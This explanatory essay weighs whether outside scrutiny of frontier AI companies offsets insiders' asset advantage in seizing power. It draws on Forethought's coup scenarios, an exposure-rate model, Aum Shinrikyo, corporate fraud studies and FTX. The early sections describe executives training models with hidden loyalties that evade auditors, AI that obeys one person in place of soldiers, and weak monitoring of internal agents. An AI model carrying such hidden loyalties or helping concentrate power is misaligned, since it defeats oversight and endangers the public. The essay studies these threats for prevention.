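# Whether Public Scrutiny of Large AI Companies Offsets the Advantage Their Assets Give Insiders

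## The claim that large AI companies are watched too closely to misuse their assets

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. This takes data centres, billions of dollars and a large technical staff. The companies usually use a new system internally before they sell it, sometimes for months, and during that time it is an unreleased model, available to the company but not to the public. Insiders are the few people, most of them executives, who can direct a company's models, computing power and money. Their asset advantage is the head start that everything their company already owns gives them over a rogue group, meaning a small group outside any AI company or government that wants to seize power or do mass harm.

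A common reply is that large AI companies have a head start but are also watched more closely than a rogue group would be. They have to deal with securities regulators, investors, competition authorities, reporters, legislators and their own employees, while a rogue group doesn't publish accounts or answer questions from the press. This scrutiny could offset the advantage of the company's assets if watchers caught insiders early enough and somebody then stopped them. That depends on what each watcher can see and how fast, whether anyone acts, and whether the company or the government of the day can stop the watcher from watching.

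### What insiders might do

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest statement of the worry. It identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize a state with the help of AI. Their argument starts from the fact that every ruler so far has needed soldiers and civil servants, any of whom can refuse an order or talk about it. AI systems that did the same work could obey one person. An executive could also have one generation of models train the next to have a hidden loyalty, which outside auditors with weaker AI might never detect. Even if no army or ministry ran on AI, an executive with sole use of the best model for weapons design, hacking or political strategy would have an advantage nobody else could match. These scenarios all assume AI well beyond the systems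 that existed when the paper was published in April 2025.

Company leaders get that sole use by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in the development process to obtain it. Davidson made this point to Daniel Filan in an August 2025 episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk (episode *46*). Davidson also ranked AI-enabled coups second to a takeover by AI itself and above AI-assisted terrorism with biological weapons, but acknowledged not having thought about the comparison in depth. Davidson reasoned that few people want everyone dead, those who do tend to have few resources, and nearly everyone with power has an interest in keeping dangerous systems away from them. But many people want more power, and Davidson expects a good number of them to control AI as a matter of course.

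Outside scrutiny plays no part in that comparison, so it is the obvious place to push back.

### Why size might be a handicap

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, whose argument this claim challenges, also provide the best support for it. They write in their Forethought report that building military force has so far been "inherently slow and visible". It takes many people a long time, and others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national one.

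The arms industry's record is weak evidence that public scrutiny stops companies from misusing their assets. In an interview with AXRP, Davidson could not name an arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over the country buying them. The nearest corporate precedents were rich American firms in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic". Davidson's explanation for the lack of takeovers by arms manufacturers is that weapons have needed soldiers, whom the military trains and who take the rule of law seriously, and that several rival suppliers would have had to collude. Neither obstacle has much to do with regulators or reporters.

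The argument that large AI projects are easier to watch dates back at least to 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed project size and government monitoring in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter for a reading group, states that foresee a very fast rise in AI capability may want to monitor the projects involved or take them over. Very large projects might be easy to monitor, but small ones designed from the start to be secret would be hard to trace. Bostrom added two complications that still matter. The group that works on a project can differ greatly in size from the group that controls it. Authorities may also fail to notice what is going on, for instance because firms and academics with political motives fight the idea that their research is dangerous.

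In the discussion under Grace's summary, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought a state was considerably more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for a rapid jump in capability that took the world by surprise.

The burden of proof seems to lie with those who worry about misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that concentration of power does not by itself show that a catastrophe will happen, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail.

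Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's explanation is mostly about speed. They expect that AI from a single project could put more thought into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that automated factories would need no workers who might talk. In the story they use to illustrate this, the company hides very little. It raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge industrial base of factories and general-purpose robots. The government understands enough to try to break it up as a monopoly, but it acts too late, and the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

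### The company and the people who run it

Most scrutiny focuses on the company as a whole. Accounts, merger filings and most news coverage describe what it earns, buys, sells and promises. An outsider can learn a lot from them about a new data centre, but not what the chief executive has asked a model to do.

Insiders can also disguise misuse as the company's ordinary business. The Forethought report concedes that there is no sharp line between some preparations for a coup and legal activity such as lobbying. A search for software flaws looks much the same whether the searcher means to patch them or exploit them, and some patterns of misuse would show only across many sessions. An executive who wants unmonitored access to a model can cite productivity or legal liability. A rogue group lacks that cover, so if thirty people with no product rent a warehouse full of AI chips, the order itself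 is suspicious.

Insiders might still be caught. Davidson told AXRP that a company has a harder technical task than a head of state, because a head of state can demand loyal AI systems openly and claim legal authority for it, while a company would have to hide the loyalty. Its employees might run their own tests, records of the training data might survive, and somebody with a better testing method might examine the stored model five years later. Davidson suspects that for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, the result of the executive's own analysis would be "seems like you might get caught". In this account, the people who would do the catching are engineers and technical auditors, who have access that a securities regulator does not.

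Law has begun to cover how AI companies use their models internally. In April 2025, according to Forethought, no rule required a company to disclose publicly what its internally used models could do. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cited California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit summaries every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used their models, including to build other models. Neither text specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments, and Charnock and colleagues still found outside oversight limited. They list misuse by company insiders among the dangers.

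The companies' own staff do not see everything either. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people review less than 0.01% of internal AI agent activity, and automated monitors cover most of the rest. Companies' disclosures about this oversight are voluntary and sporadic, and each company uses its own metrics.

### Who can demand what

A scrutiny channel is one way in which outsiders learn what a company does. The main ones, in roughly American terms, are these:

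| Who looks | What they may demand | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Securities regulators | A prospectus before a company sells shares to the public, regular reports afterwards, documents and testimony in an investigation | Hold up the sale, sue for penalties, ask a court to bar executives from running listed companies |
| Investors | Before they pay, whatever they can bargain for; afterwards, what contracts and company law allow | Withhold money, sell, vote against directors, sue |
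| Competition authorities | Internal documents about a merger or a suspected abuse of market power | Seek to block a deal or break up a company, or settle for binding promises |
| Reporters | Public records; otherwise only what sources choose to give | Publish |
| Employees | Little by right beyond what their work shows them | Refuse, resign, tell a regulator or a reporter |
| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony that bear on a case before them | Award damages, issue orders, punish crimes |
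| Legislators | Testimony and documents, by subpoena where a committee's rules allow | Question executives in public, change the law |
| AI safety authorities | Risk summaries, under laws such as SB 53 | Seek fines |

Many of the strongest powers to scrutinize a company apply only after a specific event. A prospectus is required only when a company sells shares, merger review happens only when there is a merger, and a civil court acts only when someone sues. Insiders whose plan involves no such event avoid this scrutiny. Reporters can investigate at any time, but they cannot compel answers and can only publish what they find.

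Detecting misconduct is therefore different from stopping it. Exposure occurs when someone able to object learns of the misconduct. Response is action after exposure that stops it, and publicity alone does not count. Recent promises by the companies mostly concern exposure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Evaluators with that access could see things that no filing contains. The paper ends with the questions of who holds the switch, who decides to use it, and who is accountable if they don't, all of which concern response.

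### A simple model

The visibility argument combines a claim about time (force is slow to build), one about exposure (others notice) and one about response (they shut it down). It becomes easier to argue about with a symbol for each:

chance of success = q × exp(−r × λ × T)

Here q is the chance that the actor's assets would suffice if nobody interfered, T is the number of years the plan needs, λ is the yearly rate of exposure, and r is the chance that each exposure brings a response. If exposures come at random, responses come at a rate of r × λ a year, and the chance of getting through T years without a response is exp(−r × λ × T).

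Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI company. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| | q | T (years) | λ (per year) | r | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | about 0.21 |
| Rogue group | 0.01 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 0.006 |

The example assumes that the company is under heavy scrutiny. Its exposure rate, a λ of 0.7, is seven times the rogue group's and means roughly even odds of exposure within the year. The insiders are still about 33 times as likely to succeed, because their assets are 30 times as likely to suffice and they need to stay hidden for one year instead of five.

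For scrutiny to cancel the advantage with everything else unchanged, λ for the company would have to rise from 0.7 to about 7.7, or one exposure every seven weeks. A better response rate would not be enough alone, since even raising r to its maximum of 1 lowers the insiders' chance only to about 0.15. The original λ of 0.7 would be enough if the insiders needed eleven years instead of one. This is why the argument from military history sounds convincing, but it may not carry over, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to shorten T.

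The result is also sensitive to q, and this helps the other side. If the insiders' assets gave them a q of 0.03, only three times the rogue group's, a λ of about 3.1 would be enough. Someone who thinks present AI would add little to a coup attempt can therefore accept the formula and remain unworried.

### What the model leaves out

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used the same exponential form to estimate how long conspiracies can stay secret. It gave each conspirator a small yearly chance p of leaking, so that N conspirators produce a leak rate of 1 − (1 − p)^N a year, and estimated p from three exposed scandals. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as conspirators, which lowers the estimate of p, and assumed that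 the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the time of exposure. That gives a p of about 4 in a million and a leak rate for the whole programme of at least 0.12 a year. The same assumption gives about 0.12 for a scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI (six years) and 0.03 for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis (25 years). These rates are lower bounds and cover only leaks from inside, but they still suggest that a rate of 0.7 is on the high side and 7.7 is very unlikely.

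This kind of estimate depends heavily on how many people know the secret. At the highest rate Grimes derived, a 2.45 in ten thousand chance of a leak per person per year from the FBI case, a secret known to ten people would leak about once in 400 years. A company may employ thousands, but the estimate should count only those who know what the insiders are doing.

There are good reasons to distrust such figures. Grimes could only use conspiracies that had been exposed, and those that stayed hidden might have had far lower leak rates. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's case does not succeed and that at least some types of conspiracy do not tend to fail. For AI companies, then, λ is unknown, and even less is probably known about r. Grimes avoided r by assuming that a single leak ends the conspiracy, but the scandals do not support that assumption. Frederic Whitehurst,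 the FBI scientist who eventually exposed the forensic failures, wrote his superiors hundreds of letters about them between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. People were raising ethical questions about Tuskegee in the mid-1960s, some years before Peter Buxtun's disclosures turned it into a public scandal in 1972.

A constant λ is also a simplification. In a follow-up paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes explicitly assumes that the process is memoryless, meaning that a secret that has lasted five years is no more or less likely to come out than a new one. When the rate varies, λ × T must be replaced by the rate added up over the whole period, a change Grimes made to the original formula in *Correction* (2016). This matters because insiders can choose when to act. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect less scrutiny in a war or another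 crisis, so insiders who wait for one would face that year's low rate rather than the average.

The formula also treats the government's response to each exposure as independent of its earlier responses, but a government that has ignored the first report about a friendly company may well ignore the next nine. Suppose r = 0.5 means that half of all possible governments always act and the other half never do. Then the insiders' chance stays at or above 0.15 however high λ is, which is more than twenty times the rogue group's chance. In that case, more watchers are of little use unless some of them can act without the government's consent.

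The formula omits a possible benefit of scrutiny. It gives the chance of success for people who try, but fear of exposure may keep many from trying. The Forethought report relies on this deterrent effect when it suggests that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if an easy opportunity arose. It also warns that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power.

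Regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator or lawmaker towards the interests of those it is meant to regulate, also enters the model by lowering λ or r. A law that lets a company report less lowers λ, and an agency that reads the report but does not act on it lowers r. In the worked example, capture that halved both would raise the insiders' chance only from 0.21 to about 0.27, because scrutiny had a modest effect to begin with. If λ were 7.7, high enough for scrutiny to cancel the advantage, the same halving would raise their chance from 0.006 to about 0.11, roughly eighteen times as high.

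## A group outside corporate scrutiny: Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, does not fit well with the visibility argument's assumptions that a rogue group has few assets and that hardly anyone watches it. The sect was rich, and parents, neighbours, lawyers and police officers had been noticing its crimes since 1989, yet it went almost undisturbed for more than five years.

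### Money, scientists and noodle shops

Asahara Shoko, a yoga teacher, started Aum Shinrikyo in 1984 with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. By 1995 it had 40,000 to 60,000 members, about three quarters of them in Russia, and more than $1 billion in assets. The 1995 figures come from *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that drew on government sources and interviews with former members. Followers seeking a higher state of consciousness had to hand over everything they owned. The sect also extorted money from towns that didn't want it nearby, and one community apparently paid it $9.2 million to leave.

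Asahara organised Aum into 24 departments that copied those of the Japanese state. The science ministry had more than 300 members, and the chief chemist reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than the university. Former members told the Senate subcommittee's staff that Aum had recruited about 100 serving and former soldiers, though the military admitted to only 20.

Like insiders at a company, Aum could pass off its purchases as ordinary business. It owned a computer retailer, noodle restaurants, a fitness club and a babysitting firm. Japanese newspapers, citing the police, reported that its computer company had paid a Taiwanese supplier about $300 million over three years. Only Asahara's inner circle understood what the sect really was, and most members seem to have known nothing about the murders and the sarin, so fewer people could expose it.

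### The two sarin attacks

On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, about 100 miles west of Tokyo, near a building where three judges were staying. The judges were due to rule on a lawsuit by local landowners against the sect. Seven people died and hundreds fell ill, including all three judges, and the court postponed its verdict, as the sect had intended.

In the second attack, on 20 March 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Reports from that year give 12 dead and about 5,500 injured, and later counts give 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. According to police evidence described by the Senate subcommittee's staff, Aum's leaders had learned that the police were about to raid them and hoped the attack would disrupt the investigation.

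The raid went ahead two days later. *How Terrorist Groups End*, a RAND Corporation study (Jones and Libicki, 2008), reports that police searched 25 Aum sites that day and that about 2,500 staff worked on the investigation. Police arrested Asahara on 16 May, and by early September they had carried out over 500 raids and arrested 398 followers. Aum lost its status as a religious corporation in December 1995, and a court declared it bankrupt the following March.

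### Six years of warnings

The authorities could have acted much earlier. Kakimi Takashi, who headed the criminal bureau of Japan's National Police Agency at the time, used the agency's records to reconstruct the delay in a 2025 book, which Nippon.com reviewed under the book's own title, *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* Together with the Senate staff's chronology and other accounts, it gives this sequence:

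| When | What reached the authorities | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Families complained that Aum kidnapped and beat recruits | Did not stop the kidnappings |
| November 1989 | Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer for members' families, vanished with his wife and baby son; an Aum badge lay in their home | Made no arrests |
| June 1993 | About 100 people in Tokyo complained of fumes from a building linked to Aum | Learned the cause only after the subway attack |
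| April 1994 | Lawyers told police in Kanagawa that Asahara's sermons mentioned sarin | Made no search |
| July 1994 | A strong smell spread near Aum's compound in Yamanashi | Went to the compound, could not get in and dropped the matter |
| August 1994 | Police learned that a Matsumoto victim was a judge in a case involving Aum, and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin | Began to see how dangerous Aum was |
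| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory found sarin residue in soil from near the compound | Discussed a raid for months |
| February 1995 | Aum kidnapped a notary office official in Tokyo, who died | Set a raid for 22 March |

The list is incomplete. Hirata (2001), a member of a lawyers' group that opposed Aum, records another report to the Kanagawa police in September 1994. Even without that report, eight warnings in about six years is more than one a year, over ten times the rate the worked example assumed for a rogue group. The example also assumed that nine in ten exposures would bring a response, but only the last of these eight warnings did.

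### Why the police waited

Part of the explanation is legal. Japan's Religious Corporation Law of 1951, a reaction to the persecution of religion before the Second World War, gave registered religions tax exemptions and unusually strong protection from state interference. Jones and Libicki write that the police were cautious about complaints against registered groups. The law also barred the police from preventive surveillance, and the domestic intelligence agency had been set up to watch communists. A scholarly *Timeline of Events in the “Aum Affair”* dates Aum's registration to August 1989, three months before Sakamoto disappeared.

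Police boundaries caused further delay. Late in 1994 only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had jurisdiction to investigate Aum. The national police agency wanted Tokyo's elite detectives on the case, but it knew of no Aum crime in Tokyo until the kidnapping of February 1995. It also feared losing officers in a raid on a sarin plant and needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. Japan changed the law in 1996 so that local forces could pursue organised crime across prefectural borders.

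Nobody had connected the evidence about Aum. The Nagano police spent the first weeks after the Matsumoto attack investigating the wrong suspect, a local resident who kept chemicals at home. In Australia, two Aum members had pleaded guilty in 1993 to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft. Yet a senior American law enforcement official told the Senate subcommittee's staff that Aum "weren't on our radar screen".

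People involved disagree about whether the police could have prevented the subway attack. One investigator told the Nippon.com reviewer that nobody could have foreseen it, while Kakimi accepts some blame for what The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) calls "indecision". An outside analyst, Kyle Olson, did predict in January 1995 that the unnamed terrorists he blamed for the Matsumoto attack would strike the Tokyo subway next.

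The charges the police eventually used also suggest that they could have acted sooner. According to Jones and Libicki, most of the arrests were for kidnapping or drug offences unrelated to sarin. Families had been reporting kidnappings since 1989.

### Harm without power

Aum came much closer to mass harm than to seizing power. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate subcommittee's staff that the subway attack could easily have killed tens of thousands of people if the sect had not made mistakes preparing it. Several years without a response may therefore be nearly enough time for a group that only wants to kill.

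Even this poor result was the best that Aum's weapons projects achieved. The sect planned to make as many as 1,000 rifles, but police found mostly parts and a few finished guns. The fullest account of its chemical and biological work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study that former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig led for the Center for a New American Security. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which discusses the study, calls the biological programme a failure.

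Scrutiny may have helped even when it produced no direct result. Senate staff describe a theory that the police visit of July 1994 frightened Aum into destroying equipment it had used in the Matsumoto attack, so the group did not have that equipment for its attack in Tokyo.

Even with better weapons, Aum would have had no clear way to get the country to obey it. Asahara and 24 other members stood for parliament in February 1990, and all of them lost. After that, its leaders counted on catastrophe. Asahara preached that a war between Japan and the United States would destroy most of the population and that the sect's followers would survive to build a new world. The plan gave soldiers, officials and the surviving public no reason to obey Aum. The insiders in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenarios would not face this problem, because the AI systems they control would already be doing the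 work of soldiers and officials.

Other violent groups have rarely won either. Jones and Libicki examined 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that ended other than by splintering, 114 turned to politics, 107 were defeated by police, 27 achieved their goals and 20 were defeated by military force. None of the religious groups that ended had achieved their goals. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Size may partly result from survival, since groups that last longer have more time to recruit. Aum's membership looks large on this scale, but far fewer of its members knew about the violence.

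### A rogue group with a downloaded model

AI could supply some of the expertise that Aum spent years recruiting. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer seeing how they use it. These open-weight models are only slightly weaker than the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

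The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. For cybersecurity, which matters more to a group planning an attack, Epoch's Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers can tune a model for a test they have seen.

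These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they understate insiders' lead. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A rogue group can avoid some of the delay by paying for the newest closed model, but then the company can monitor its requests. To avoid being monitored, the group must therefore use models somewhere between three and ten months behind the best released closed ones.

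Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes far less money than Aum had. The model, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of one server with eight high-end AI chips. The company's insiders, however, can use whole data centres on a problem. To match them, a rogue group would have to buy or rent so many chips that sellers might notice.

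### Who checks a large order

Sellers of computing power have few legal duties to find out what a customer is doing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud providers, which rent out computing power. They would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks, according to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, a summary by the law firm Crowell. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document.

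Rules on chip exports are stricter, but they are mostly about countries. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips to any subsidiary of a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the subsidiary is. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered sales of some chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which issues the licences, requires the buyer to show adequate security procedures.

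The two members of Congress who introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 say these controls restrict the sale of chips but don't adequately cover renting them. The bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but would not require them to, the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

These measures might catch a foreign group, unless it smuggled the chips. None of them would require a seller to report an American group that buys or rents chips at home, so detection would depend on the seller becoming suspicious and choosing to report it. A large order would look normal if it came from a computer retailer like the one Aum ran. Even if the police learn of a purchase, that may not help much. Japanese police knew about Aum's chemical purchases by August 1994, seven months before the subway attack.

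A rogue group is thus "unwatched" only in the sense that securities regulators, investors and competition authorities have no power over it. Ordinary people and local police may see much of what it does. Aum was plainly not "without assets", since it had a billion dollars, although that money bought nothing that could govern a country.

It is uncertain how far this applies to other groups, because few violent groups have had so much money or such strong legal protection. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, observes that security services still treat Aum as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism, and discusses whether this has distracted them from more conventional threats. Aum's compounds, fumes and kidnappings also drew attention, and a few people running a downloaded model on one server would attract much less.

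## How often misconduct at large companies is found out: fraud studies and FTX

Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, a large listed company in the United States must publish its accounts, pay an outside auditor to check them and answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Outside scrutiny should therefore work better at these companies than at most organizations. Economists have studied one kind of misconduct at them, fraud, and their best estimate is that about a third of it comes to light.

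### What new auditors found at Arthur Andersen's former clients

Nobody can count hidden frauds directly, so *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) studies companies that came under close scrutiny through a historical accident. When the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, the scandal also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose clients included about a fifth of all large listed American companies. Those clients all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully. Reporters also searched these companies for frauds like Enron's, as did short sellers, who make money when a share price falls.

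For any group of companies,

share caught = share committing fraud × chance of catching a fraud

Only the share caught is observable. But this equation holds both for Andersen's former clients and for everybody else, so one can divide one version by the other. Suppose fraud was equally common in both groups before Enron fell. Then the share committing fraud cancels out. Suppose also that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, so that the chance of catching one there was 1. That leaves

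chance of catching a fraud in normal times = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among Andersen's former clients

If 2% of ordinary companies get caught and 6% of Andersen's former clients do, ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003, so fear of the extra scrutiny cannot have deterred it. Since fraud is hard to define, they used four measures. Their published totals and ratios imply these counts:

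| Misconduct exposed | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors brought to light | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts ("restatements"), clerical errors excluded | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds, from shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
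| Accounting cases the SEC pursued | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues argue that the two higher figures probably overstate detection. A new auditor cannot make the SEC bring a case, and will rarely notice misconduct outside the accounts, such as the auction house Sotheby's fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Dyck and colleagues therefore pool the other two measures, which gives a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

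Despite Andersen's reputation, its clients do not seem to have been unusually dishonest. Dyck and colleagues checked eight signs of fraud or manipulated accounts for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies on any of them. In 2004 to 2006, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed misconduct. The estimate assumes that the new scrutiny caught all fraud, which is surely false. Any fraud it missed would put the true share of fraud that is found out below a third.

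The estimate's figure for auditors rests on only seven cases at Andersen's former clients, and it doubles to 0.59 without communications and transport companies. The restatement figure is much more stable, but a restatement need not involve fraud. Nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting judgements that others would have let pass, which would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was.

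In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, gives a total of 10%. The interval of 7% to 14% reflects only the uncertainty about that share. Using the 0.47 from the shareholder lawsuits instead would give a total of 7%. The detected frauds are all alleged, because the companies settled before a court could rule on intent.

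A comparison by company size gives the visibility argument some support. At companies with assets below $750 million, 29% of securities fraud was detected, compared with 47% at large ones. Lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much. However, restatements and SEC cases do not show the same pattern, and even the smaller companies publish accounts, which a rogue group does not.

### Who exposes fraud, and after how long

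An earlier study by the same economists looked at who does the catching. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collected 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had set events in motion. For Enron they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called its whistleblower. In 64 cases the company's own managers or directors revealed the fraud, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and ordinary employees exposed the other 152:

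| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Share weighted by penalties and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Press | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
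| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to look for fraud, together exposed 26 cases, the same number as employees did. Dyck and colleagues favour the explanation that employees and industry regulators come across fraud in the course of other work, while a securities regulator has to search for it. Even a tip may not be enough, since the SEC failed to act against the fund manager Bernard Madoff despite six substantive complaints.

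Employees also expose a larger share of frauds when they can be paid for reporting them. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In healthcare, where the government is a big customer, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Without such a reward, employees have little to gain by reporting fraud. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. An employee who reports the misuse of an AI model could not count on this reward, because the misuse might not have cost the government any money.

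The median fraud that outsiders or employees exposed had lasted 1.2 years, measured by the period the shareholders' lawsuit covered. Frauds that the SEC exposed had lasted 1.9 years, and those that analysts exposed about nine months. Dyck and colleagues capped the length of each fraud at three years, which does not affect the median.

Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of λ, the yearly rate of exposure in the worked example. If a third of frauds come to light, and half of those are exposed within 1.2 years, then about one fraud in six is exposed in that time. Assuming a constant rate, λ is roughly 0.15 a year. Using 0.15 instead of 0.7 raises the insiders' chance of success from 0.21 to 0.28. The λ needed to cancel their asset advantage, 7.7, is about fifty times this estimate.

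### What FTX's investors did not insist on

Private companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic were while they grew, face less of this scrutiny. Their investors have to do their own checking, known as due diligence. That checking can fail badly, as it did with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried and two partners opened FTX in May 2019, and it went bankrupt in November 2022 after passing billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

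According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Bankman-Fried, FTX raised more than $1.8 billion, nearly all of it between July 2021 and January 2022. About 90 American investors supplied $1.1 billion of this. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested $225 million across two funds, according to PYMNTS, and Singapore's state investment firm Temasek lost $275 million. Euromoney's *Temasek bares its soul on FTX failure* also lists SoftBank's Vision Fund and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the investors. The last round valued FTX at $32 billion.

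Bankman-Fried sent potential investors a spreadsheet for each funding round. Beltran (2022) spent nearly two days studying two of these for *Leaked FTX documents offer clues* and found them disorganised, with some wrong labels and no clear account of how FTX valued its tokens or its debts. None of the big investors got a board seat. FTX often raised money without a lead investor, so each stake was small, and an executive who had declined to invest told Beltran that a 2% stake doesn't get an investor a board seat.

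According to Fortune (2022), FTX's board consisted of Bankman-Fried and two employees, and it held no meetings. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya recalled that after his firm looked into FTX and recommended that it set up a proper board, someone at FTX called back and swore at them. Other firms invested without requiring a board. John Ray, who had overseen Enron's bankruptcy, took over as FTX's chief executive for its own. In a court filing quoted in another Fortune (2022) article, he wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

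Some investors did check FTX. *Why due diligence by investors can still fail to uncover red flags* (Singapore Institute of Directors, 2022) reports that Temasek spent eight months on due diligence, which included a review of audited accounts. Those accounts showed a profit. Sequoia partner Alfred Lin said that his firm had asked whether FTX and Alameda were independent of each other, and that FTX had said they were.

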